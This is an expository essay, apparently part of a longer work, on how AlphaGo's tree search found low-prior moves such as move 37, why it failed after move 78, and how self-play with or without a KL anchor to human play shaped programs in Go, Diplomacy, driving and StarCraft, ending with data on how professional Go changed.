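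AlphaGo played better with priors from the network trained to imitate human games than with priors from the copy improved by reinforcement learning, although the copy was the stronger player. Part of the explanation is that the imitation network spreads its probability over more moves. Suppose that move A wins 60% of the time and move B 59%. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards always playing A, because it rewards only winning and not keeping a good second choice. The imitation network has to predict many different players, some of whom prefer B, so it gives both moves a substantial probability.

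Giving B that much probability slightly weakens a program that plays without search, but it helps a program that searches, because the search can compare A and B and may find that B is better in this position. If the improved copy gave B a probability of 0.1%, the search would probably never try B in a position with 100 visits.

Silver and colleagues said only that the variety of human moves was presumably the reason. Flattening the copy's probabilities more strongly might have removed some of the difference, but it could not have helped where the copy ranked moves in the wrong order. Still, their explanation fits the formula well. If it is right, the human data that made move 37 look so unlikely also helped AlphaGo search widely in most other positions.

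### Drawing samples and keeping the best

A simpler way to find unlikely moves is best-of-n selection. The program draws n moves at random from the policy, scores each one and keeps the highest. The chance that the draws include a move of probability p is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1/10,000, the chance of drawing the move at least once is 63% with n = 10,000 draws and reaches 95% with about 30,000. Best-of-n is also limited in how far it can depart from the original policy. The program can't select a move it hasn't drawn, and the chance of drawing it is at most n × p, so no move becomes more than n times as probable as before. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is therefore at most ln n, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 draws.

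Tree search can consider a move with a very low prior probability without having to sample it by luck, because the rules of Go give a complete list of legal moves, at most 361 points and a pass. A program could run the value network once on the position after each legal move, which would have taken about 325 evaluations when choosing move 37. AlphaGo's selection rule is less thorough, but it includes every legal move from the start and gives each one a bonus that grows until the search tries it.

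That doesn't always make it faster than sampling. The next table uses the same assumptions: c = 5, a favourite with a prior of 50% and nearly all the visits, and an unvisited move that starts 0.1 behind.

| Prior of the move | Simulations before search first tries it | Draws for a 63% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 66 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49,500 | 10,000 |
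| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 million | 100,000 |

When P is very small, sampling tries a move sooner than AlphaGo's rule does, because the number of draws grows in proportion to 1/P while the wait under AlphaGo's rule grows with the square of 1/P. If all moves had the same value, the search would divide its visits in proportion to the prior, and it would take around 10,000 simulations to try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, about as many as sampling. The wait in the table is longer because unvisited moves are assumed to be slightly bad.

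Tree search has an advantage over best-of-n mostly because it keeps checking a candidate after finding it. Best-of-n typically scores each candidate once, and the highest of 10,000 scores tends to be an overestimate. Tree search returns to the candidate thousands of times and looks for the opponent's best replies. If the first score was too high, Q usually falls and the search visits other moves instead.

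This check depends on finding the right replies, which may also have low priors. Plaat contrasts Monte Carlo tree search with minimax, the older method behind chess programs such as Deep Blue. Researchers used to minimax made sure that the program tried every move as far ahead as it could look, because a harmless-looking move may lead to a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search works by "deliberately missing moves". This was a large improvement in Go, but the search can miss the deep attacks that minimax was meant to catch.

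### Move 78

Lee Sedol won the fourth game of the match, on 13 March 2016, after AlphaGo had held a strong position for the first half. At move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones. Google gave this move the same 1 in 10,000 figure as move 37. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79 (WGBH, *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). The value network's output was around 70% at that point and didn't fall sharply until move 87.

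A common explanation at the time was that the search had skipped the wedge because of its low prior. That can explain why AlphaGo allowed the move, and it would also mean that AlphaGo had little earlier search to reuse when Lee played it. But it doesn't explain AlphaGo's reply at move 79, because the wedge was then on the board and AlphaGo could spend all of that turn's simulations on finding an answer.

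AlphaGo probably had a good answer to Lee's wedge at move 78. Michael Redmond reviewed the game carefully and concluded that the wedge did not work, Garlock (2016) reported the next day in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. In June 2016 Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, said that DeepMind had fixed the problem and that the program now answered move 78 accurately and kept Black's advantage. A poster in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* thought the wedge was still Lee's best move, because it was the most complicated and the most likely to cause a mistake. Both judgements can be right, since in a losing position a move that fails against perfect play may still be the best one to try.

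AlphaGo's main failure was thus that it misjudged the position after the wedge. The selection rule suggests how such an error can persist. If the search wrongly gives its preferred reply a Q of 0.4, which is a 70% chance of winning, and the other replies have much lower scores, it won't try one with a low prior until it has run hundreds of thousands of simulations. It can correct the preferred reply's value only by finding White's strong continuations several moves later, in positions that get far fewer visits. This explanation is a guess, because DeepMind hasn't published the priors for the correct reply or for those continuations, but it is consistent with the eight moves that passed before the estimate fell.

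Move 78 therefore posed a different problem for the search than move 37 did. The search had to find an accurate answer in a tactical fight, starting from wrong evaluations, whereas at move 37 it had to find one unusual move of its own whose value it could judge fairly well straight away. Current programs still have some of this weakness. Wu considers precise calculation in sharp positions the weakest part of modern Go programs, and says professionals occasionally still beat them at it.

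People watching could not easily tell such a failure from an unusual but sound decision. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let one of its own groups die, which looked like another blunder. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's official commentary, Fan checked the program's data and found that it "was not confused the way it had been in game 4", since its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. That alone is weak evidence, because the estimate had also stayed high when AlphaGo made its mistake in game 4. The rest of game 5 is stronger evidence, because the estimate rose from 76% at move 80 to 92% at move 144 and AlphaGo won. Fan still called the exchange foolish by the standard of finding the best move.

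After the loss, Silver cancelled the team's plans for the following day until they had worked out what was wrong, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). In an interview summarised by Hsu (2020), he said that AlphaGo's play had "holes" that showed up in roughly one game in five, and that he had predicted before the match that it might lose a game this way. One loss in five games matches that rate, although five games are too few to confirm it. Silver did not think that people could remove such errors by hand. In *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he said that the way to correct these "delusions" was to have "more iterations of reinforcement learning", so that the program could find its own mistakes.

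## How self-play training changes the moves a policy proposes

At move 37 in Seoul, AlphaGo's search selected a shoulder hit to which the policy network had given a probability of about one in ten thousand. The game did not change the network, so if a similar position had come up in the third game, the network would have given the move about the same probability, and the search would have had to find it again. A program can retain such discoveries by training its policy network on the moves its search selects. The network then proposes those moves sooner, both in the same position and in similar ones.

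Self-play with search changed AlphaGo Lee's value network but not its prior. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both the prior and the value, and trains it through self-play with search.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

The network starts with random weights. For each position, it outputs a probability p(a) for every legal move a and a value v for the position as a whole. The program plays games against itself and trains the network on those games. The new network replaces the old one if it plays better.

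At each turn of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. It rescales each move's share of the visits with a temperature T to get probabilities π(a), then draws its move from them. For the first 30 moves T is 1, so the program plays a move with 10% of the visits 10% of the time, which keeps the openings varied. After that T is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move. Move 37 would come after this switch, so the program would play a rare move there only if it had more visits than any other.

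After the game, the program stores each position with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + 0.0001 × ‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the value. The second compares the network's probabilities, p, with those from the search, π, and is smallest when the two are equal. The third keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its data. If the network gives a move 0.01% and the search gives it 10%, the move adds 0.1 × 9.2 = 0.92 to the second term. It would add only 0.23 if the network had also given it 10%, so training raises the move's probability.

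Imitation learning fits the same formula, and for the policy the only difference is that the target is the human's move instead of the search's move probabilities. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on the KGS games, with π = 1 for the human's move and a much smaller weight on the value error. This network matched the human move in 60.4% of held-out KGS positions. It also predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but was a weaker player.

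Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it after winning more than 55% of them, a lead of about 35 Elo points. The best network then plays the next 25,000 games of self-play. DeepMind's three-day run produced 4.9 million games. Training makes the network more likely to propose the moves that the search selects, and no step in this loop measures how closely the program resembles human players.

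AlphaGo's earlier reinforcement learning could also make an unlikely move more probable, but only slowly. The policy gradient learns only from moves the program plays, so a move with a probability of 0.01% gets feedback in about one position in 10,000. The gradient's average push on a move is the move's probability, p(a), times how far its value exceeds the policy's average. For a move at 0.01% whose value is 0.1 above average, the push is 0.00001. In AlphaGo Zero, the push is π(a) − p(a), which is about 0.01 if the search gives the same move 1% of its visits. The two pushes are on different scales, so their ratio means little, but only the first shrinks in proportion to the move's current probability.

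Self-play training improves the policy only when the search disagrees with the prior. Wu notes that with too few simulations, the visit counts usually stay close to the prior, so the policy hardly improves. KataGo therefore ran full searches of 600 and later 1,000 simulations on a quarter of its turns, and trained only on those turns. It played the rest quickly to finish more games for training the value estimate.

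The visits also stay close to the prior when all moves have the same value. Training then changes the policy little, so a network that started from human games should keep proposing the moves humans usually play wherever several moves are equally good. A network that started from random weights doesn't begin with this bias toward human moves, so some of the difference between AlphaGo Zero and human players could be arbitrary, with neither choice better.

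### Random noise at the root

A weakness of this loop is that if the search never tries a move, the network learns to rate that move even lower. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a search needs about 49,500 simulations before it first tries a slightly bad-looking move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, but a self-play search runs only 1,600.

DeepMind dealt with this by adding random noise to the prior at the root of each self-play search:

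P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a).

The noise η comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which generates random sets of probabilities that sum to one. A parameter this small puts most of the probability on a few moves and almost none on the rest. With 325 empty points and the option to pass, any given move gets at least one extra percentage point of prior in about 2% of searches. That is enough for the search to try it, since a move with a prior of 1 in 100 in the earlier example gets its first visit after only 66 simulations.

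If one position per game suits a fifth-line shoulder hit, the noise will raise the move's probability to 1% or more in roughly 560 of the 25,000 games in a batch. Usually the search will find the move unpromising and return to others. When the move works, it will receive more visits than the prior alone would have produced, and the network will learn from those visits.

The noise affects only the first move of each search, not the replies further down the tree. But every position that occurs in a self-play game is the root of its own search, so the noise can lead the search to try an unusual reply once a game reaches the position where that reply can be played.

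A good move can still go unnoticed. In informal tests, Wu saw cases where noise led the search to a good move, but the first evaluation was poor and the search never came back to it. KataGo therefore guarantees each move that has received any visits a minimum of

√(2 × P(a) × total visits).

In a search of 1,000 simulations, KataGo's forced minimum for a move with a noisy prior of 1% is between four and five visits. The moves promoted by noise are usually bad, so training on these extra visits would teach the network to propose bad moves. KataGo therefore removes the visits that the ordinary selection rule would not have made before it trains the network. Wu compared two networks and found that this pruning lowered the probability of many bad moves near the edge of the board.

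Very small probabilities therefore mean different things in different networks. In AlphaGo's imitation network, 0.01% was an estimate of how often strong amateurs would play a move, whereas in a self-play network a probability that small can come partly from noise in the training searches.

### An illustration of a move's rise

A series of modest steps can greatly increase a move's probability. In this invented example, each round of training multiplies the odds of one move by about 5.06 and leaves the relative probabilities of the other moves unchanged. The move's probability rises from 0.01%, the figure for move 37, to 25%, the prior that a recent KataGo network gave that move. The table also shows each policy's divergence from the previous policy and from the first, measured as D(new‖old).

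| Round | Probability of the move | Divergence from previous round | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.26% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 6.2% | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.18 | 1.74 |

The probability grows by a factor of 2,500 in five rounds. No single round changes the policy by a KL divergence of more than 0.18, and the five divergences add up to only 0.24, but the divergence between the first and last policies is 1.74. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. A designer who checked only that each new policy stayed close to the previous one would not notice how far the policy had moved from human play.

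If the move kept its advantage, two more rounds would raise its prior to 63% and then to about 90%. A prior that settles near 25% suggests that other moves have about the same value, which is what Wu found for move 37.

Real training is less regular than this, because AlphaGo Zero's rounds do not multiply the odds by a constant, and a move's probability can also fall if later versions find a good answer to it. But multiplication is a reasonable model, and some methods use it directly. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained programs for five small board games, including 9-by-9 Go, without any tree search during training. Each new policy maximised expected value minus β times its KL divergence from the current policy, plus a bonus of α times its entropy, which rewards spreading probability over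 many moves. Without the bonus, each round multiplies the odds between two moves by exp(lead/β), where the lead is the difference in their values. A lead of 0.1 with β = 0.062 gives a factor of about five, as in the table.

With the bonus, the logarithm of the odds after a round is

(lead + β × old log odds) / (α + β).

The influence of the starting policy is therefore multiplied by β/(α + β) each round. If α is a tenth of β, less than 1% of it remains after 50 rounds. Ota and colleagues started from random networks, but the formula would apply equally to a policy that starts from human play. A penalty for leaving the current policy makes the changes gradual and the learning more stable, but it doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

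### Anchoring a policy to human play

To keep a policy near human play, designers can measure the penalty from a fixed policy τ that imitates humans. The program then looks for the policy y that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ D(y‖τ),

where Q(a) is the value of move a and λ is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one move to another brings no gain, so Q(a) − λ ln(y(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move. It follows that

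y(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

In the previous section, a single search acted as optimisation with a penalty that faded as simulations increased. Here λ and τ stay fixed. If the penalty in the five-round example had been measured from the original policy, the move's probability would have reached 0.05% in the first round and stayed there, however long training continued.

The formula also shows how large an advantage an unlikely move needs. Suppose that τ gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000 and that all the alternatives have the same value. For the penalised policy to play the move half the time, exp(lead/λ) must be 9,999, so the lead must be about 9.2λ. With λ = 0.01, that is a lead of 0.092, or 4.6 percentage points in winning probability. With λ = 0.1, the required lead is 46 percentage points. Values run from −1 to 1, so the lead can't exceed 2, and the policy can't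 play the move half the time if λ is above about 0.22.

A move that is no better than the alternatives keeps its human probability, however small λ is. If KataGo's evaluation is correct and other moves were about as good as move 37, a program with this penalty would have played move 37 in about one in 10,000 such positions. It would almost certainly have chosen another move in the game, and its position would have been almost as good.

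### Human-like search in chess and Go

Experiments that try to predict people's moves show most clearly how a human prior affects search. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) took its imitation networks for chess from Maia, a project that models ordinary online players. Each Maia network had learned from about 10 million games by players in one rating band. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016.

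They then added a tree search of just 50 simulations, with both the prior and the values learned from human games. They varied the constant c in the selection rule, because a larger c keeps the search closer to the prior. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the program's first choice matched the human move.

| Players to predict | Network alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
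| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

A little search made the predictions more accurate, but search that was only weakly tied to the prior made them less accurate. The gains are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1. Predictions for stronger chess players improved more, and at a lower c, probably because these players look further ahead and are more sensitive to small differences in value.

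Search also made the programs much stronger. In 1,000 games per setting against the network without search, some versions won more than 90% while still predicting human moves better than the network did. Strength and resemblance to human play can therefore increase together, at least up to a point, so search does not in itself make a program play strangely. AlphaGo's search departed from human play when it ran far longer and evaluated positions with a value network trained on self-play.

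### Games that need shared conventions

A Go program that abandons human conventions is at a disadvantage only if its new moves are worse. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has an equilibrium strategy, and in a balanced game a player who follows it does not lose on average, whatever the opponent's habits. A joseki is a convention, but a player can abandon it without the opponent's cooperation.

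This guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium strategy, and a trained network approximates one. It also fails in games with more than two players, even if their scores add up to a constant, because two players can gain by working together against a third.

Diplomacy is a board game of this kind, in which seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can coordinate only through their moves. A player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

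Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, without any human data. They first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% after an adjustment for luck. It was stronger than the best humans, though a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.

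In the full game, the same method produced a program that played badly among other programs. Each test placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. The programs SearchBot and HumanDNVI-NPU used human data.

| Single player | Six opponents | Average score of the single player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
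| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Whichever program was alone did poorly, even SearchBot among six copies of DORA, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's losses. The last two rows are the most convincing, because the two versions of DORA differed only in the random seed of their training. Each had apparently settled on its own conventions and could not cooperate with players who used others. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the full game has several incompatible equilibria, and that self-play can end up in one that humans don't use.

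Jacob and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping search close to a fixed policy trained to imitate humans. On each turn, their program took up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation policy and searched for an equilibrium among them, with a penalty of λ D(y‖τ) for moving each player's strategy y away from the imitation policy τ. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six imitation players. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and also predicted humans better.

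Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so under the 9.2λ rule, an action that humans would choose once in 10,000 times needs a lead of 92 percentage points at λ = 0.1, which practically rules it out, but only 0.9 points at the weaker penalty of λ = 0.001. Such an action would rarely be among the 30 candidates, however, so the candidate list kept the program near human play regardless of λ.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the anchor during self-play training as well, as described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They entered two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a tournament with 62 human participants. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

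| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of humans | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the margins are one standard error. Fifty games are too few to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or BRBot, but its lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors. The tournament also tested DORA with real people, not just programs that imitate them, and the result was similar to its 11.0% against SearchBot.

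Diplodocus hardly restricted its own moves. When it predicted what all the players might do, it assumed λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but from the second turn on it chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, a lead of less than a tenth of a percentage point can raise a 1 in 10,000 action to even odds. The anchor mainly kept the program's model of the other players realistic, along with the values it learned from games among such players. A program can therefore make unusual moves in a game that relies on conventions if it correctly predicts how people will respond.

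Starting from human data was not enough to achieve this. DNVI, one of the comparison programs, began with policy and value networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play without an anchor. It got worse at predicting human moves as it trained. Against a mixed group of programs, it averaged 15%, compared with 20% for a version that kept using the original human policy to propose moves during self-play, and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. The first two differed mainly in whether training could change the proposals, and in this setting changing them hurt performance.

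### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving depends even more obviously on conventions, since a car that consistently follows its own rules of the road is still dangerous. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), simulated cars learned by self-play to reach a destination. The reward was +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. One group of policies learned from this reward alone, while another also had a KL penalty towards a policy that imitated human drivers. The penalty was D(τ‖y), the same direction of KL that tree search uses, so it mostly punished a policy for giving up things that humans do.

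The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, in which all other road users followed their original paths. Policies from pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%, and an anchor trained on three hours reduced it to 0.6%. A pure imitation program trained on 52 days of driving, with some fine-tuning, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Collisions were also less severe with the anchor. Of the collisions that a policy caused, 2.0% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the anchor.

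Shared conventions probably explain only part of this improvement. The 30-minute anchor also cut collisions from 1.0% to 0.2% among copies of the same policy, which share their conventions by definition. The anchored cars were also slower, taking an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene instead of 38. Cars earned more reward for arriving sooner, so pure self-play encouraged speeding, and imitating humans partly corrected for that. However, the anchored cars left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

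The recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car, so these figures don't measure how the policies would perform on a real road. In the 200 most difficult scenes, even the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Still, the experiment suggests that anchoring a policy takes little human data when the policy can learn the rest through self-play.

### StarCraft and the use of human data for exploration

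StarCraft II is an important exception to the distinction between two-player games and games of convention. In the video game's usual competitive form, two players build economies and armies and try to destroy each other. Neither needs the other's cooperation, but DeepMind's program AlphaStar still benefited from staying close to human play.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they used a KL penalty to discourage the policy from diverging from the imitation policy. They also sometimes rewarded the program for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. Imitation alone ranked the program above 84% of human players on the official servers, and the final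 version ranked above 99.8%.

To measure what each use of human data contributed, the researchers repeated the training on a smaller scale, with one map and one pairing of the game's three factions.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
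| The same with rewards for human strategies as well | 1,540 |

In this game, reinforcement learning without a penalty for departing from human play gained only 84 points over imitation. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it.

Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to exploration. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it tries aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. It would have to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps by chance to discover that aircraft are worthwhile. The human data kept the program using such strategies until it had learned to play them well.

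AlphaGo Zero could manage without human data because an unusual move in Go is a single choice from at most 362 options. Noise added at the root of the search can lead the program to consider the move, and the search can then immediately examine the replies. AlphaStar had no tree search and about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Its rating of 149 without human data comes from a limited training budget, so much longer self-play might have closed some of the gap. But at that budget, this version mostly failed to find good strategies, human or otherwise.

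## Which human Go openings self-play kept and which it dropped

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so any human openings it played were ones it found through self-play. Its games therefore give some idea of how much human theory a program rediscovers when it isn't rewarded for playing like people. It rediscovered a good deal, then replaced some of it with sequences that professionals had not known.

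### One network design, two kinds of training

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with one of the same architecture trained on the KGS games, testing both on professional games from the GoKifu collection. In the table, a block is a group of layers. The third column gives the percentage of positions in which the network's top choice was the professional's move, and the last column gives the mean squared error in predicting the winner (lower is better).

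| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was 5.3 percentage points more accurate at predicting moves than the self-play network of the same size. But when DeepMind combined each network with tree search, the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

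The prediction figures support only a mild version of this. A network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move in about half of all positions. No network could get close to 100%, because professionals choose different moves in the same position. The human-trained network's 54.3% is a rough estimate of the achievable maximum, and probably a low one, since it was trained on amateur games. The network that Jacob and colleagues trained on professional games matched 57.8% of professional moves, on a different set of games. The larger self-play network, which also trained for longer, matched professional moves more often than the smaller one. One would expect the opposite if longer self-play steadily led away from human play, although the difference in network size may have affected the result.

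Agreement percentages for whole games probably overstate the similarity in openings, because they include many moves that are practically forced. Any strong player finds a move that saves a large group from capture, for example. The percentages also count only the network's top choice, so a human move that the network ranked second lowers the score as much as one it ranked two-hundredth.

The comparison is also less controlled than it looks. DeepMind used the same network design for both, but the self-play run produced about 30 times as many games as the KGS set in the 2016 paper contained. To stop the human-trained network from memorising results, DeepMind also gave its value error only a hundredth of the usual weight. The text of the AlphaGo Zero paper says this network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but it did worse in the paper's table. It may therefore have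 lost to AlphaGo Zero as much because it judged positions poorly as because it chose human-like moves.

AlphaGo Zero's best-known result, its win over AlphaGo Lee, is even harder to interpret as evidence about human data, because the two programs also had different network designs. The 20-block version overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it won 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, using 4 TPU chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. To measure the effect of network design, DeepMind trained four designs on the same self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one, in which each block adds its output to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's final 40-block version was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so better network design could explain most of that difference.

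AlphaGo Master is the fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it had the new design but started from human games. The 40-block version of Zero beat it 89–11. Human data was unnecessary at this level and may have held Master back, though the two programs also differed in other ways.

### What self-play found in the corners

Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaGo Zero's corner play through its three-day training run. At 3 hours the program greedily pursued captures, much like a human beginner. At 10 hours its favoured corner sequence included a weak move, apparently at the 1-1 point, the corner of the board. Its games at 19 hours showed a grasp of life and death, influence and territory. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in a form that professionals also play. It later found a variation new to human players and came to favour it.

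Five human joseki appeared during training: the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, the attach and draw back, the 5-3 point press and a pincer joseki involving the 3-3 point. DeepMind gives the time when each sequence first occurred, which is an easy standard to meet in a run of millions of games. None of the five ever exceeds a frequency of 0.4% in DeepMind's plots. Still, chance can't explain them. A player choosing at random among about 360 points would produce a particular six-move sequence about once in 2 quadrillion tries, and some of these joseki are longer. The network must have learned to propose most of their moves.

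DeepMind chose the five joseki it showed, and they are a tiny sample of those that people have worked out. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver said that self-play discovered all of the joseki that humans played, but the published timeline isn't enough to establish that. He also said that the program then discarded some of them in favour of its own, and gave the knight's move pincer as an example.

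A joseki can disappear from a program's games because the program has found a better reply somewhere in the sequence. If White can improve at the tenth move, Black has a reason to avoid the whole sequence, so a small change in the evaluation of one late position can remove ten moves of theory from play. A joseki can also disappear because the program has settled on a different sequence of equal value and self-play gives it no reason to switch. DeepMind's frequency plots can't distinguish these cases, because that would require evaluations of both sequences.

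Outside the corners, AlphaGo Zero learned most of the concepts in a human textbook, including ko fights (repeated captures of a single stone), capturing races, endgame technique and the value of keeping the initiative. It sometimes learned them in a different order than people do. Humans learn ladders, zigzag chases across the board in which the attacker keeps reducing a string of stones to its last liberty, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The delay may have occurred because a search has to work through the chase one move at a time, while a person can treat it as a repeating pattern and follow the diagonal by eye. With 1,600 simulations, the search will rarely reach the end unless the network already proposes the right moves.

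AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go theory in training without having access to it, which shows that people had the main concepts right and many of the sequences nearly right. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, as saying in 2017 that computers show humans to be "completely wrong" about Go, but AlphaGo Zero's training doesn't support so sweeping a judgement.

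### The new moves of 2017

DeepMind described the opening changes in most detail for a version of AlphaGo that was first trained on human games. Baker and Fan reported in April 2017 that this version usually played modern joseki, and they picked out two departures.

The 3-3 invasion is an old move, but human players had long considered it unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo played it early in the game. In the textbook sequence, the invader makes several further exchanges that secure the corner but also strengthen the opponent's wall, which is worth most when the board is still empty. AlphaGo left out those exchanges and played elsewhere. Its corner was a little less secure, but it could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and the opponent got only moderate influence. The traditional objection therefore held only for the full sequence.

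The other was in the Magic Sword, a notoriously complicated family of joseki. Normally one player takes the corner and the other takes the side. AlphaGo often gave up access to the outside in return for territory, which left the opponent with a powerful wall. It then approached the wall, which could become a target if the opponent did not reinforce it. Baker and Fan say most players would not have considered this line. They also show a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, for only four points of territory, to keep White's groups apart.

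The early 3-3 invasion departs only narrowly from human play. The unusual choices are when to start it and when to stop, and a network trained on human games would predict many of the moves in between. Nate Morse, the Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, says people expected to copy the programs' new patterns but learned instead that a player can break off almost any pattern early if the position elsewhere on the board justifies it.

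AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, also came to favour a 3-3 invasion. This makes it less likely that the move was an accident of one training run, although the two programs shared most of their learning method. Professionals took the invasion seriously at once. By the time of Baker and Fan's post, at least one had played the shortened invasion in an official game, and the Korean professional Kim Jiseok had won a tournament game with the new Magic Sword line.

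### How professional play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the wider effect using 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo choose a move in the same position and compared the player's chances of winning after the two moves. A move scored 97 if it left the player's chance 3 percentage points lower than KataGo's move did. The average score was almost flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

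They also looked for the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody in the database had played before. These moves began to come earlier in the game, even though the growing number of recorded games should have pushed them later. The next table gives average move quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves played before strong programs appeared. It is calculated from the study's regression, which adjusts for player and move number.

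| Type of move | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 points on average by playing a novel move instead of following a known sequence. Afterwards they lost only 0.1.

Shin and colleagues argue that memorising engine moves can't fully explain the change in professional play. About 40% of the human moves in their data matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the 60% that didn't. It rose in moves 21 to 50, where nearly every game is already unique, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice. The increase in novelty remained when they added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database as if those games had been played before 2016.

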